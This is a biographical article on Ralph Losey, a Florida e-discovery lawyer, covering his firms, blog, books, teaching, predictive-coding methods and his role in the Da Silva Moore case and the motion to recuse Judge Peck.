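# Ralph Losey: e-discovery lawyer, teacher and author of the e-Discovery Team blog

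## Career: from Florida litigation to national e-discovery counsel

Ralph Losey is a retired Florida lawyer who practised from 1980 to March 2026. He was a commercial litigator in Orlando until 2006, when he began to specialise in e-discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties find, preserve and exchange relevant electronic records. Lawyers know him for the e-Discovery Team blog, which he has written since 2006, for his books and university teaching, and for his part in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis*, the 2012 case in which a federal court first approved the use of machine learning to review documents. Since late 2022 he has written mostly about generative AI.

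Much of the detail about Losey's career comes from his own résumé and website. Legal and local press and his firms' announcements confirm the outline from 2008 onwards.

### Why e-discovery became a specialty

Suppose a company dismisses a sales manager and she sues it for age discrimination. Her lawyers ask for every message about her performance or the decision to dismiss her. The company stores several million emails. Its lawyers have to stop the automatic deletion of old messages, work out whose mailboxes matter, copy those mailboxes without altering them, search them, read the results, withhold privileged correspondence with counsel, and hand over the rest.

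Document review can easily cost more than the claim is worth. In an interview for eDiscovery Daily Blog's *eDiscovery Trends* (2012), Losey accepted five dollars a document as a working figure and said that nobody should look at 100,000 documents in a $250,000 discrimination case. At that price the review would cost $500,000, twice the amount in dispute. A client with $25,000 to spend can pay for the review of 5,000 documents, so the result depends on which 5,000 the lawyers read. Predictive coding software learns from lawyers' relevance decisions and ranks the remaining documents, and Losey considered the ranking the exciting part.

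Cost and a change in federal rules together made this a separate field of practice. Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil lawsuits in US federal courts, took effect on 1 December 2006 and made "electronically stored information" a category of evidence in its own right. Opposing lawyers now had to discuss it near the start of a case, including the form in which each side would hand it over. A party could decline to search sources such as old backup tapes if it showed undue burden or cost, and courts would not ordinarily punish a party that lost data through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems. To use these provisions, lawyers had to know how their clients' computers stored and deleted records, or find someone who did.

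Large firms responded by setting up dedicated groups. Littler, a large employment firm that represents management, founded its e-discovery practice in 2007. In autumn 2011 the Cowen Group, a staffing and consulting firm, surveyed 47 of the 200 top-ranked American law firms. According to Littler's *True Grit* (2012), 53% had an e-discovery practice group, another 39% had a task force, committee or dedicated lawyer, and 8% had none of these. Most respondents ran such departments themselves, so the survey probably overstates how common they were.

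### Orlando, 1980 to 2006

Losey earned a BA from Vanderbilt University in Nashville in 1973 and a law degree from the University of Florida in 1979; his Best Lawyers profile, *Ralph C. Losey*, gives the same dates. On e-Discovery Team's *About* page, he writes that he began using computers in law school in 1978. Two years later he joined Subin, Shams, Rosenbluth, Moran, Losey & Brennan, an Orlando firm where he rose from associate to partner. According to his résumé, *Ralph Colby Losey* (2024), he ran the firm's information technology from 1982 to 1992 and then managed the firm until 1996.

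He also describes himself as one of the first attorneys on the internet and the creator of one of the country's first legal websites, FloridaLawFirm.com. More specific entries in his résumé show an early involvement in computer law, including a 1991 Florida Bar certification as a mediator of computer law disputes and an article that year in the *Florida Bar Journal* on the legal protection of databases. But he published two articles in 1991 on ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefit plans, which was closer to his paid work. He mainly practiced commercial, real estate and insurance litigation, with computers as a sideline.

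In 1997 he moved to Katz Kutter, a firm with offices in Orlando and Tallahassee, and in 2003 to Akerman Senterfitt, then Florida's largest law firm. He was a partner at both. By early 2008 his cases had produced more than 70 published opinions, according to the Jacksonville Daily Record's *Your e-discovery field guide* (2008), which drew on a press release.

Trial work shaped his view of discovery. "I was a trial lawyer," he told eDiscovery Daily Blog, and he complained that some vendors and analysts treated discovery as an end in itself. His rule of thumb is that jurors remember about seven documents. A lawyer therefore does not need every relevant record, only enough highly relevant ones to be fairly confident of having found the handful that will decide the case. A ranking tool suits this approach much better than it suits a search for everything relevant.

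Losey writes on e-Discovery Team that his practice in these years included "the successful prosecution of the largest qui tam case in history". A qui tam case is a suit under the False Claims Act, a Civil War statute that lets a private whistleblower sue on the government's behalf someone who has defrauded it, and keep a share of the money recovered. Losey gives no case name, defendant, year or amount, and does not say whether he led the case or was one of several lawyers on it, so the claim rests on his word until someone identifies the case. His résumé lists him as founder and chair of Katz Kutter's False Claims Act practice group, which makes some involvement in such litigation believable and suggests a date between 1997 and 2003, but it lists no record-setting case. "Largest" could also refer to either the total recovery or the whistleblower's share, and a record set around 2000 may have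 been broken since.

### Akerman Senterfitt, 2006 to 2010

Losey specialised in e-discovery while at Akerman Senterfitt, where he co-founded the electronic evidence and e-discovery practice group in 2006 and chaired it until 2010. In February 2008, the Jacksonville Daily Record described him as a shareholder in the Orlando office who led the firm's e-discovery team with a colleague, Michael Simon. The team drew lawyers and information technology staff from offices in Florida, New York, Washington and Los Angeles.

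It acted as "national e-counsel" in large lawsuits, coordinating the discovery work of the local lawyers a client had hired in different places. It was also developing a service to help companies that had not yet been sued organise their own internal e-discovery teams, with advice on budgets, record retention, software and the notices used to tell employees to stop deleting things. This service reflected an argument Losey was making on his blog at the time, that lawyers could not handle electronic evidence without working with technologists.

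### National e-discovery counsel at Jackson Lewis

Jackson Lewis, a national firm that represents only employers, hired Losey as a partner in Orlando in the spring of 2010. Fuchs (2010), in *Jackson Lewis Nabs 4 New Partners*, reported the move on 4 May and already called him an electronic discovery expert. Two years later the firm had more than 700 lawyers in 49 locations and was handling over 5,000 lawsuits, about 300 of them class actions.

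His title there was national e-discovery counsel, the lawyer who directs a firm's handling of electronic evidence across all its offices. Without common standards, lawyers handling a discrimination suit in one city and a wage claim in another could each improvise a way to preserve and search email. Losey says he designed uniform national standards, built consensus for them and enforced them, and also advised clients and the firm's own attorneys. He was in charge of e-discovery services and training (Jackson Lewis, 2016).

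The work of Paul Weiner, national e-discovery counsel at the rival firm Littler, gives an idea of what the job involved day to day. The American Lawyer (2010) reported that his team of four lawyers and fourteen support and technology staff worked on ten to thirty cases a week. The team drafted preservation notices, led the conferences where opposing lawyers negotiate the scope of discovery, argued discovery motions in court and planned cheaper ways to search large collections.

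Sources differ on how exclusively Losey practised e-discovery. According to Jackson Lewis, he had practised nothing else since 2006, but *Ralph Losey*, a Legal Talk Network profile from about 2015, describes his practice as "general employment litigation and e-discovery". Losey's own word is "primarily", which is probably the safest description.

### Handing the data work to Kroll Ontrack

In June 2012, Jackson Lewis stopped doing its own technical e-discovery work and gave it to Kroll Ontrack, a data recovery and e-discovery company. Losey had spent nine months reviewing the firm's internal service, according to a Legal Intelligencer article that Atchley (2012) reposted as *Should Law Firms Outsource E-Discovery*. Kroll would carry out forensic investigations, collect, process and host the data, and supply the software, including predictive coding. Jackson Lewis kept the work that requires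 a law licence, such as advising clients, interviewing witnesses, negotiating with opponents, arguing motions and directing computer-assisted review.

The firm's associates would review the documents in small matters, and Kroll's review centre would do it in matters too large for them. The principle that legal work stays with the law firm therefore applied less strictly to document review, the most expensive stage.

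Losey published five reasons for the change, which eDiscovery Daily Blog summarised in *Five Reasons to Outsource Litigation Support*. The first was that collecting and processing data is a technical business outside a law firm's core competency, and a firm has no particular reason to own one. The second was that the work was too complex for generalists. Third, a firm that keeps its own department must keep buying hardware and software, whereas a firm that sends all its clients to one vendor can negotiate a low rate. Fourth, mistakes are more likely outside a firm's field, and a firm may build the price of that risk into the rates of clients who never use the service. The fifth reason was ethical. The American Bar Association's model rules warn of possible conflicts when lawyers sell clients law-related services that are not legal advice. Jackson Lewis had the vendor bill clients directly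 and let them choose a different vendor.

Losey defended the policy in a 2016 debate that Casler (2016) reported in *ediscovery should it be in or out*. He said the old litigation support department had never really made a profit, so closing it cost the firm nothing. He was surprised that Kroll bid less for the work than the department had charged. Jonathan Sablone, a litigation partner at Nixon Peabody, took the other side. Sablone said that an in-house team was cheaper and quicker in small and medium cases, because a lawyer could walk down the hall for an answer, and that it kept sensitive data in fewer hands. He too would outsource very large cases.

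The two disagreed most directly about small cases. Losey said that most of the 3,000 new lawsuits his firm took on each year were small and that outsourcing still saved money. Both men may have been right about their own firms. A firm with thousands of similar employment suits can negotiate a bulk price that a firm with a mixed practice cannot. Sablone had also added his equipment gradually, whereas Jackson Lewis faced a large new investment to stay current. Casler reports no prices from either man. The third speaker, Dominic Jaar of the accounting firm KPMG, had once brought e-discovery in-house at a company to save money and now called that idea "totally naïve", given what new technology and training had cost. Jaar had since owned an e-discovery vendor, so he was not quite neutral. Littler, whose practice most resembled Jackson Lewis's, had built its own data centre instead of outsourcing.

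According to his résumé, Losey sat on Kroll Ontrack's advisory board from 2011 to 2018, so he had a tie to the vendor before his firm selected it. Jackson Lewis (2012) did not mention this when announcing the deal. The tie makes his praise for Kroll Ontrack less useful as evidence, but it does not weaken his general case for outsourcing, which would apply to any competent vendor.

Jackson Lewis chose Kroll again after two years and more than 250 projects, Legal IT Professionals reported in *Jackson Lewis reaffirms Kroll Ontrack as its preferred ediscovery solutions provider*. That is about 125 projects a year, so if the firm was already taking on 3,000 lawsuits annually, roughly one in 24 needed Kroll's help. By his own count, Losey was supervising more than 500 review projects a year by 2021, all using methods based on machine learning.

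### Losey PLLC, arbitration and retirement

Losey left Jackson Lewis in 2021 and became a partner at Losey PLLC, a small Orlando firm, in January 2022. He writes that he went there to practise with his son, Adam Losey, and his daughter-in-law, Catherine Losey, both lawyers. He did not start the firm, which a client had already reviewed in September 2021 on Avvo's *Adam Colby Losey* page, calling it "always our choice law firm". Adam Losey is the most likely founder. Foley & Lardner's *Losey Interviewed in eDiscovery Daily Blog* (2013) shows that he was still an associate at another firm in March 2013, so he would have founded Losey PLLC between then and September 2021. But neither Ralph Losey's account nor the firm's sponsored profile in Orlando Magazine's *2025 Orlando Lawyer Spotlight* (2025) identifies a founder.

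At the new firm he returned to a broader practice of technology advice, contracts and litigation. He has since written that the arrival of generative AI in late 2022 brought him back to legal technology work after he had retired from large-firm practice. According to his résumé, he had already been practising again for most of that year when ChatGPT appeared, so the new software changed the focus of his work more than it prompted his return to practice.

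He also became an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties to a dispute use instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, included him on its technology, commercial and employment panels. He says he sat in dozens of cases, but the number is hard to check because most arbitrations are private. The Orange County Bar Association had already certified him as an arbitrator in 1989.

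Losey began winding down his practice in 2025 and retired as an attorney and arbitrator in March 2026, according to the short biography on e-Discovery Team. He still writes and teaches an online course.

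## The e-Discovery Team blog, the books and the teaching

Losey started the e-Discovery Team blog in 2006 and named it after his main argument. He explains there that he thought e-discovery too important and too technical for any one profession. Lawyers know what a case is about, technologists know where a company keeps its records, and search specialists know how to find things in them. Vendors and educators have other skills. The team he had in mind was a group of lawyers and IT staff, usually with someone from business management, who handle a company's e-discovery together.

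*The three roles important for any internal e-discovery team, plus one*, a post on Law Department Management Blog, proposed a similar mix. Losey agreed in a comment but added that every company needed its own design. He had a commercial interest in the idea because he was developing a service at Akerman to help companies build such teams.

In *Lawyers Behaving Badly* (2009), a Mercer Law Review article, Losey explained why lawyers could not manage e-discovery alone. He observed that judges seemed to complain about lawyers' conduct more in e-discovery than in any other area of law. He blamed ignorance of technology, excessive zeal for the client, a weak sense of duty to the court and the other side, and legal incompetence. He thought ignorance mattered most, and attributed it to the kind of person who becomes a lawyer and to law schools, most of which taught nothing about e-discovery. His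 evidence included what vendors told him privately about their customers. Adding technologists to the team addresses the ignorance but does little about excessive zeal, which Losey hoped to curb by persuading opposing lawyers to cooperate.

The blog was weekly in its early years. Losey wrote long essays full of case law, cartoons, song lyrics and jokes, and answered readers who argued with him in the comments. Each autumn he reworked the year's posts into a book.

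### Keyword search as a game of Go Fish

One of his most quoted e-Discovery Team posts is *Child's Game of "Go Fish" is a Poor Model for e-Discovery Search* (2009). Losey thought that lawyers searched email much as children play Go Fish, where players try to collect matching cards by guessing what the others hold. The lawyer requesting documents cannot see the other side's files, so he guesses at words that might appear in them. He also keeps his requests vague, because a precise request would reveal his strategy. Lawyers defend this secrecy under the work-product doctrine, which protects a lawyer's preparation for a case from the opponent. As a result, the lawyer who can see the files does not know what to look for.

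Losey wrote that such searches often had a precision of 10%, meaning that one in ten of the documents they found was relevant, and a recall of 20%, meaning that they found a fifth of all the relevant documents. If a company holds 1,000 relevant emails, a search at those rates returns 2,000 emails, of which 200 are relevant. Reviewing all 2,000 at five dollars each costs the company $10,000, and the search misses the other 800 relevant emails. Losey gave no source for the 20%, and one reader asked where it came from.

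He proposed a different game, based on the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, in which children look for a man in a striped shirt in a crowd. The requesting lawyer describes Waldo, meaning the evidence he wants and the issue it concerns. The responding side designs the search because it knows its own people, jargon and computer systems. It explains what it did and hands over everything it finds, whether helpful or harmful to its case, except privileged documents. After reading the results, the requesting lawyer can ask for a second, narrower search. If he refuses to cooperate, the responding side proceeds without him, and Losey wanted judges to uphold any reasonable search unless someone showed bad faith.

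Craig Ball, an e-discovery specialist who often debated Losey, made the best objection in the comments. He agreed that the responding side should design the search, but said requesting lawyers had not started the practice of guessing at keywords. Responding lawyers had asked them for keywords so that they could blame them later if the search failed. Ball asked how a requesting lawyer with no objective way to compel production could stop the responding side, which controlled the data, from designing a search in its own favor. He added that requesting lawyers often cannot describe the evidence they need. They know what was done and that the evidence is somewhere in the other side's data. In Ball's experience, responding lawyers also did not know their clients' data nearly as well as Losey assumed.

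Losey replied that the problem affected both sides, since they usually had similar burdens in his commercial cases, and that the solution was trust followed by transparency. He told another sceptic to document any refusal to cooperate and take it to the judge. That answer is weak when one side holds nearly all the data. His clients at Jackson Lewis, which he joined the following spring, often faced a single worker with few records, and in such cases his proposal gives control of the search to his own client. Another reader suggested that a neutral expert test each side's search on a sample of its files, which would answer Ball's objection better, though at extra cost.

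Judge Andrew Peck later cited the essay, and the phrase spread. In remarks on ComplexDiscovery, an e-discovery news site, Losey said that opposing lawyers still wanted to search for the word "complaint", as if witnesses wrote their emails in the language of the lawsuit. He also said more bluntly that "keyword search sucks". Biederman and Burke answered in *Is use of keywords in e-discovery a game of 'Go Fish?'* that lawyers should ask how to use keywords, not whether to. This is compatible with Losey's original essay, in which he criticized blind guessing and expected the responding side to choose better keywords.

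### Hash values in place of page stamps

Losey's most technical early proposal was a new way to label evidence. American lawyers number documents with Bates stamps, named after a hand-held machine from the 1890s that prints the next number each time someone presses the handle. The numbers let everyone find the page when a lawyer refers a witness to "Dr. Smith 0075".

In *Hash* (2007), a law review article, Losey argued that this system suits electronic files badly. Software usually converts a file's pages to images in order to stamp them. This removes metadata, the hidden information about a file, such as who received a blind copy of an email. Duplicate files also get different numbers, and a stamp doesn't show whether someone has altered the document.

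A hash algorithm calculates a value from the contents of a file. Under MD5, a method in common use at the time, the value is 32 characters long. An identical copy produces the same value, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Vendors were already using hash values to check that files were unaltered and to remove duplicates. In one sexual harassment case, removing duplicates cut the number of emails to be produced from 17,375 to 8,660.

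Losey's own idea was to use the value as the document's name. Since 32 characters are too many to read aloud in court, he kept the first three and the last three, so that 5F0266C4C326B9A1EF9E39CB78C352DC became 5F0.2DC. An email with its author's name in front might be called "Frank Jones #A73.9B3". The parties would keep the full values in a log. He thought he might have been able to patent the scheme, but he gave it away and asked only for occasional credit.

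Shortening the value means two different files can get the same name. Bill Speros, a lawyer and litigation technology consultant, tested the scheme for Losey on 460,477 files from a manufacturing company and found 6,346 matches, or 1.4%. The rate rises with the size of the collection, though Losey treated 1.4% as the general rate. Each character has 16 possible values, so six characters allow 16⁶, or about 16.8 million, short names. Among *n* different files, the expected number of matching pairs is roughly *n*² divided by twice that figure. The formula gives about 6,300 pairs for Speros's collection, close to his count, and only three for 10,000 files. For five million files it gives about 745,000, and roughly a quarter of the files would share a name with another.

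This is less damaging than it sounds, because Losey wanted the names only for files that a party hands over or uses in testimony, a much smaller set, and lawyers could consult the full values when two names matched. He also reported that keeping four characters from each end cut Speros's matches to 24. Sharon Nelson, a lawyer and president of the technology firm Sensei Enterprises, wrote on her blog, Ride the Lightning, that the length of hash values had been a sticking point and that Losey had made them workable.

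The scheme has other drawbacks. A hash value identifies a whole file, so a lawyer still needs page numbers to point a witness to one clause of a long contract. Hash names are also not sequential, so a missing document leaves no visible gap. Losey expected checks of hash values during testimony to become common within five to ten years, and he ended the article by saying goodbye to Mr Bates. Lawyers still use Bates numbers, and hashing is used mainly at an earlier stage, when vendors remove duplicates and verify copies.

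### Cooperation between opponents

The Go Fish proposal works only if opposing lawyers are candid with each other. The Sedona Conference, a non-profit legal research institute, had begun a campaign for this with its *Cooperation Proclamation* (2008), and Losey became one of its advocates.

He argued first that the law already required cooperation. Lawyers have duties to the court as well as to their clients. The 2006 amendments to the federal rules introduced early discussion, and the rules also require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a discovery request or response. In e-Discovery Team's *Attorneys Admonished by Judge Nolan Not to Confuse Advocacy with Adversarial Conduct* (2012), he called cooperation an ethical imperative.

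His second argument was about money. In *Mancia v. Mayflower Begins a Pilgrimage to the New World of Cooperation* (2009), he reviewed the first twelve court opinions that cited the Proclamation and described what the lawyers had done to provoke them. In *Covad v. Revonet*, one side handed over 35,000 pages of email on paper. Neither side had discussed the format beforehand, and the judge made them share the cost of producing the email again electronically. The parties in *Gipson v. Southwestern Bell* filed 115 motions in a year. In a dispute over a courthouse in the Bronx, lawyers wanted to search a construction company's files for thousands of terms, including "sidewalk" and "elevator". None of this helped anyone win, and Losey wanted lawyers to save their fighting for the facts and the law, an approach he called "strategic cooperation".

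Twelve opinions in less than a year are good evidence that judges liked the idea, but not that lawyers would follow it. Losey predicted that they would. But in one of the twelve cases, *Capitol Records v. MP3tunes*, the lawyers kept sending each other self-serving letters after the judge had referred them to the Proclamation. Nelson wrote on Ride the Lightning that she had seen courteous, professional cooperation in e-discovery only a handful of times.

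Losey's own account of misconduct helps explain why. He thought lawyers' duty to their clients usually outweighed their other duties, and a lawyer who is candid with an evasive opponent may put his client at a disadvantage. A judge can remove that disadvantage, but appeals to professionalism do not. In *Mancia*, the case in Losey's title, Judge Paul Grimm found that both sides had broken the rules. He ordered them to meet, try to agree on the likely range of damages to set a sensible discovery budget, and report back.

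### The books

Losey turned the blog into books to reach lawyers who did not read blogs. He wrote on the blog that the people who most needed the material barely read anything online but respected a book from the American Bar Association (ABA). He made the first book, *e-Discovery* (2008), from his 2007 posts and a few from late 2006, and included readers' comments with his replies. The second book also had posts by two guest authors, and the ABA sent it for peer review before accepting it.

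The following list combines e-Discovery Team's *Bks & Awards* with an older biography in the National Law Review.

| Year | Title | Publisher | Losey's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | *e-Discovery: Current Trends and Cases* | ABA | Author |
| 2009 | *Introduction to e-Discovery: New Cases, Ideas, and Techniques* | ABA | Author |
| 2010 | *Electronic Discovery: New Ideas, Trends, Case Law, and Practices* | West | Lead author |
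| 2011 | *Adventures in Electronic Discovery* | West | Author |
| 2012 | *e-Discovery Stories from the Cutting Edge of Law and Technology* | iBook, sold on iTunes | Author |
| 2016 | *e-Discovery for Everyone* | ABA | Author |
| 2016–17 | *Perspectives on Predictive Coding* | ABA | Co-editor, with Jason Baron and Michael Berman |

His biographies give different totals for his books because they count different things. Losey called *e-Discovery for Everyone* his fifth book on e-discovery, which leaves out the iBook and the co-edited volume. The National Law Review biography also lists five, but it predates the 2016 book and includes the iBook. The bookseller's biography for *e-Discovery for Everyone* credits him with "seven books on e-discovery", probably by adding the iBook and the co-edited volume to the five printed books. He also wrote a chapter on internet law for a 1996 computer guide.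 Since the books consist largely of revised posts, the total is a better measure of how widely he republished his work than of how much separate work he did.

Reviewers were enthusiastic, but few were independent of Losey. Nelson recommended the first book in *Author! Author! Ralph Losey on ED* (2008) and the second in *Loving Losey* (2009), saying each time that she had not yet read it. William Hamilton, who also taught at the University of Florida, praised the first book's wit in the Jacksonville Daily Record and later contributed to Losey, Baron and colleagues' *Electronic Discovery* (2010). In its announcement in the Litigation Support Sentinel (2009), the publisher called the first book an ABA bestseller and said several judges had cited it.

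Losey collected the endorsements for *e-Discovery for Everyone* himself and joked about having begged for one. John Facciola, a retired federal magistrate judge, called him fearless and wrote that "the man refuses to be dull". Judge Grimm, in the foreword, recommended the book to newcomers and experienced lawyers. The head of Kroll Ontrack, his firm's vendor, also endorsed it, and Losey pointed out the connection. The endorsers consistently praised his style and his knack for explaining things, but people who endorse a book rarely test its arguments.

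The books have become more useful as a record because many of the older posts are now behind a password. In Losey's 2009 archive, entry after entry shows only a password prompt. The Go Fish essay and its comments can still be read without a password. For many other posts, anyone without the password cannot check what he first wrote, how readers responded or what he changed for the books.

### Teaching at the University of Florida and online

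Losey was an adjunct professor at the University of Florida's law school from 2008 to 2012. He began with an introductory course and an advanced seminar on e-discovery. In *Lawyers Behaving Badly* he had named Florida as one of the few law schools that taught the subject.

In 2010 he designed an online version, which by his own account was the law school's first accredited online course on any subject. He later offered the material on his website as a programme of 85 classes. He also made a video called *Did You Know: e-Discovery* with Jason Baron, then director of litigation at the US National Archives. An article from The Florida Bar recommended his blog and animated videos to lawyers in small firms who needed to learn the basics cheaply, as a supplement to more traditional materials.

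Losey's free TAR Course has 18 online classes. TAR stands for technology-assisted review, another term for predictive coding. Losey dates the course to 2017 in his book list, but elsewhere he traces his free training materials back to about 2010 or 2011, when his e-discovery work was narrowing to the use of machine learning in search.

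## Predictive coding in court and in search tests

Losey's interest in machine learning followed from his complaint about keywords. Predictive coding works from examples of relevant documents, so a lawyer does not have to guess which words they contain.

### How predictive coding works

Senior lawyers on the case start by reading a sample of the collection, called the seed set, and marking each document relevant or irrelevant. The software works out which properties separate the two groups and scores every other document, in some products from 0 to 100. The lawyers read another batch and correct the mistakes, and the software recalculates the scores. They repeat this until the software's predictions mostly match the lawyers' decisions. The lawyers then choose a cut-off score, read the documents above it, and check a random sample of those below it for relevant documents they missed.

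Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, pointed out that anyone with an email account already uses something similar to predictive coding, a spam filter. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, he said that training usually takes a few thousand documents. He gave an example in which the documents scoring above 50 make up a fifth of the collection but include 97% of the relevant ones.

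Three numbers describe how well a search has done. Suppose a collection of 10,000 emails contains 100 relevant ones, and a search finds 120 emails, of which 80 are relevant. Its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and its precision is 80 out of 120, or 67%. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A search that returned 1,000 emails, including all 100 relevant ones, would have perfect recall but only 10% precision. Its F1 would be 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.55.

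In a real case nobody knows how many relevant documents exist, so reviewers use the final sample to estimate how many the search missed. The search in the example leaves out 9,880 emails, 20 of them relevant. Specialists call this rate, about one in 500, elusion. Although the rate is low, the search misses a fifth of the relevant emails.

Losey calls his method multimodal search. It combines predictive coding with keyword, similarity and other searches that a person chooses, so the lawyer does not depend on the software alone to find good examples.

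### Da Silva Moore v. Publicis

Five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL Group. They alleged that MSL paid women less than men, promoted them less often and discriminated against them in a reorganisation that began in 2008. Jackson Lewis, where Losey was national e-discovery counsel, defended MSL. The two sides agreed on whose files to search, and those files came to about three million electronic documents, mostly email.

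Peck had already published his views in an October 2011 article, *Search, Forward*. He noted that many lawyers were waiting for a judge to approve predictive coding, and told them to take the article "as a sign of judicial approval" in the meantime. The case reached him the following month. At the first hearing, MSL's lawyers complained that the plaintiffs were reluctant to use predictive coding, and Peck joked that MSL must have thought it had died and gone to heaven when it drew him as judge. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that they did not oppose the technology but had concerns about MSL's plan. In January 2012 they submitted their own plan, which also used predictive coding.

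The two sides therefore argued about details. Both accepted a random sample of 2,399 documents for the seed set. MSL's senior lawyers added documents they had picked by judgment, along with the top fifty results from various keyword searches. They then coded another 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' keywords. This mixture of searches resembled Losey's multimodal method.

MSL and the plaintiffs disagreed about how much training should follow. MSL proposed up to seven rounds of at least 500 documents each, or 3,500 documents if it used all seven at the minimum size. The plaintiffs wanted two rounds of 16,555, or 33,110 documents. At MSL's own estimate of five dollars a document, its plan would cost $17,500 and the plaintiffs' about $165,550. MSL's smaller rounds would give the lawyers more chances to correct the software but far fewer examples to train it with. Peck accepted MSL's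 plan but warned that he would order more rounds, even "five or 500", if the results had not stabilized by the seventh.

Peck rejected another part of the plan, MSL's proposal to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Losey recommended this kind of budgeting, but Peck called it a "pig in a poke" because until MSL had trained the software, nobody could tell whether the 40,001st document would be junk or important evidence. He said the results mattered as well as the cost.

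The plaintiffs also lost an argument about whose email MSL should search. They wanted to include seven male colleagues, to compare the men's duties with their own. Peck left the men out of the first phase because the plaintiffs could not explain how they would search the men's email, and because they could question the men under oath instead.

Peck issued his written opinion on 24 February 2012, the first in which a court approved predictive coding. He gave five reasons: the parties had agreed to use it, there were over three million documents, the alternatives were worse, the cost had to be proportionate, and MSL had promised to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it used for training.

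He supported the point about alternatives with research and figures from the case. The keyword "training" alone matched 165,208 documents, which would cost about $826,000 to read at five dollars each. He cited a study by Herbert Roitblat and two colleagues in which two computer systems were at least as accurate as a second human review. He also cited Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who found that technology-assisted reviews required people to read only 1.9% of the documents on average. In a 1985 experiment, experienced searchers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents about a rail accident, but they had found 20%. That experiment is probably the source of the 20% recall figure in Losey's Go Fish essay, which Peck also cited.

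Peck's approval covered a case in which both sides had agreed to use the technology, which he said made the decision "relatively easy." He corrected blogs that claimed he had ordered the parties to use it. He did not decide what a court should do when the requesting side objects to predictive coding altogether, though he said he would ask that side what it proposed instead.

The plaintiffs' best technical objection was that the plan had no standard for failure. After the last round, MSL would read 2,399 random documents from those the software had rejected, but nobody had said how many relevant ones would be too many. Peck thought it was too early to decide. One highly important document might require more training, he wrote, while several that repeated known facts might not matter. His view was reasonable, but the check was fairly weak. Even if the lawyers found nothing relevant in the sample,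 up to about one in 800 of the rejected documents, or some 3,700 in a collection this size, could still be relevant at the usual 95% confidence.

At a later hearing, the parties disagreed about whether to mark an email relevant when training the software. In it, an employee who was not one of the plaintiffs asked when she would be considered for a raise. Peck warned that marking it relevant would make the software rank similar requests highly, and these might displace better evidence if he later limited how many documents MSL had to produce. He asked the plaintiffs to accept that risk without complaining afterwards. When their lawyer would not give up the right to object, Peck had the email marked irrelevant.

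### Losey's part in the case

Losey describes himself on e-Discovery Team as "lead tech counsel in Da Silva Moore". The court record shows that he worked on the case, but not that he led the technical side. He helped draft MSL's protocol but never entered an appearance, the formal step by which a lawyer joins a case, as Peck (2012) noted in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* when ruling on whether to recuse himself. Brett Anders, another Jackson Lewis lawyer, handled much of the argument and correspondence about the protocol. The plaintiffs credited the protocol to Recommind, which supplied MSL's software. Losey may well have directed the technical work from Florida, since that was his job at the firm.

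### The attempt to remove the judge

In March 2012, after losing the argument over the protocol, the plaintiffs asked Peck to recuse himself, or withdraw from the case. They did not accuse him of actual bias, but federal law requires recusal whenever someone might reasonably question a judge's impartiality.

Losey was central to the plaintiffs' argument in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Recusal or Disqualification* (2012). On 4 January, Peck had told MSL's lawyers that he knew Losey "very well" and that they could bring him in. Later that month, the two men took part in three panels on predictive coding, one in Charlotte and two at LegalTech, a conference and trade show in New York. Peck did not tell the plaintiffs about any of them. About a week after the last panel, he accepted MSL's training plan.

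In his article, Peck praised Losey's Go Fish essay. Losey welcomed the article on his blog, and Peck cited the essay again in his opinion, where he wrote that lawyers no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig" for predictive coding. Losey responded with an animated blog post calling himself a "happy guinea pig", but later took it down.

Other complaints had less to do with Losey. Recommind sponsored LegalTech. Peck had repeated his joke about heaven at two public events. At one of them, a moderator suggested that the plaintiffs' alternative was to ask for his recusal, and Peck answered, "No doubt." The plaintiffs stressed that an employer holds nearly all the evidence in a discrimination case, so a poor search by MSL could defeat their claims. Craig Ball had raised a similar objection to Losey's Go Fish proposal.

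MSL's lawyers replied in *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Recusal or Disqualification* (2012) that Losey had never discussed the case with the judge. Losey swore to this in a declaration, and Peck confirmed it when he refused to step down on 15 June. Peck said that organisers had arranged the LegalTech panels before he received the case, and that the panellists had not discussed disputed details such as the number of training rounds. Recommind was one of 39 sponsors and had paid him nothing. He estimated that fewer than a dozen federal judges regularly spoke at e-discovery conferences, and argued that if speaking disqualified them, the best-informed judges would have to stop teaching or stop hearing these cases. He also found that the request came too late, because the plaintiffs had known about his views since 2 December and about his acquaintance with Losey since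 4 January.

Peck's best argument was that both sides had proposed predictive coding, so if he had simply wanted to be the first judge to approve it, he could have approved the plaintiffs' version. This answers the charge that he favored MSL to promote the technology, but not the complaint about disclosure. He had mentioned Losey and, separately, that a proposed hearing date fell in "LegalTech week", but not that he and Losey would appear there together.

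MSL's lawyers were even less forthcoming. When Peck mentioned that he knew the firm's e-discovery counsel in Florida, Anders replied, "He knows a little bit." Peck then suggested bringing Losey in, and Anders answered only, "OK, understood." Neither side told Peck that Losey had already helped write the protocol he was about to rule on, and Peck wrote in April that he had not known. He had therefore discussed predictive coding with Losey on public panels without knowing about Losey's role in the case. A brief explanation from Anders would have let Peck disclose the panels or avoid them.

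Judge Andrew Carter, who supervised Peck's work on the case, had adopted the predictive coding rulings in April 2012. He applied a highly deferential standard of review, according to *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*. He called the plaintiffs' doubts about reliability premature and allowed them to return to court if the search failed. In November, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Carter (2012) denied the motion to remove Peck. He found neither bias nor the appearance of it, and wrote that Peck's relationship with a lawyer at the defence firm did not justify recusal. He also refused to make the plaintiffs pay MSL's costs of opposing the motion.

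The plaintiffs tried once more, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against them (*In re Monique Da Silva Moore*, 2013). It held that they had not "clearly and indisputably" shown an abuse of discretion, a very hard test to meet.

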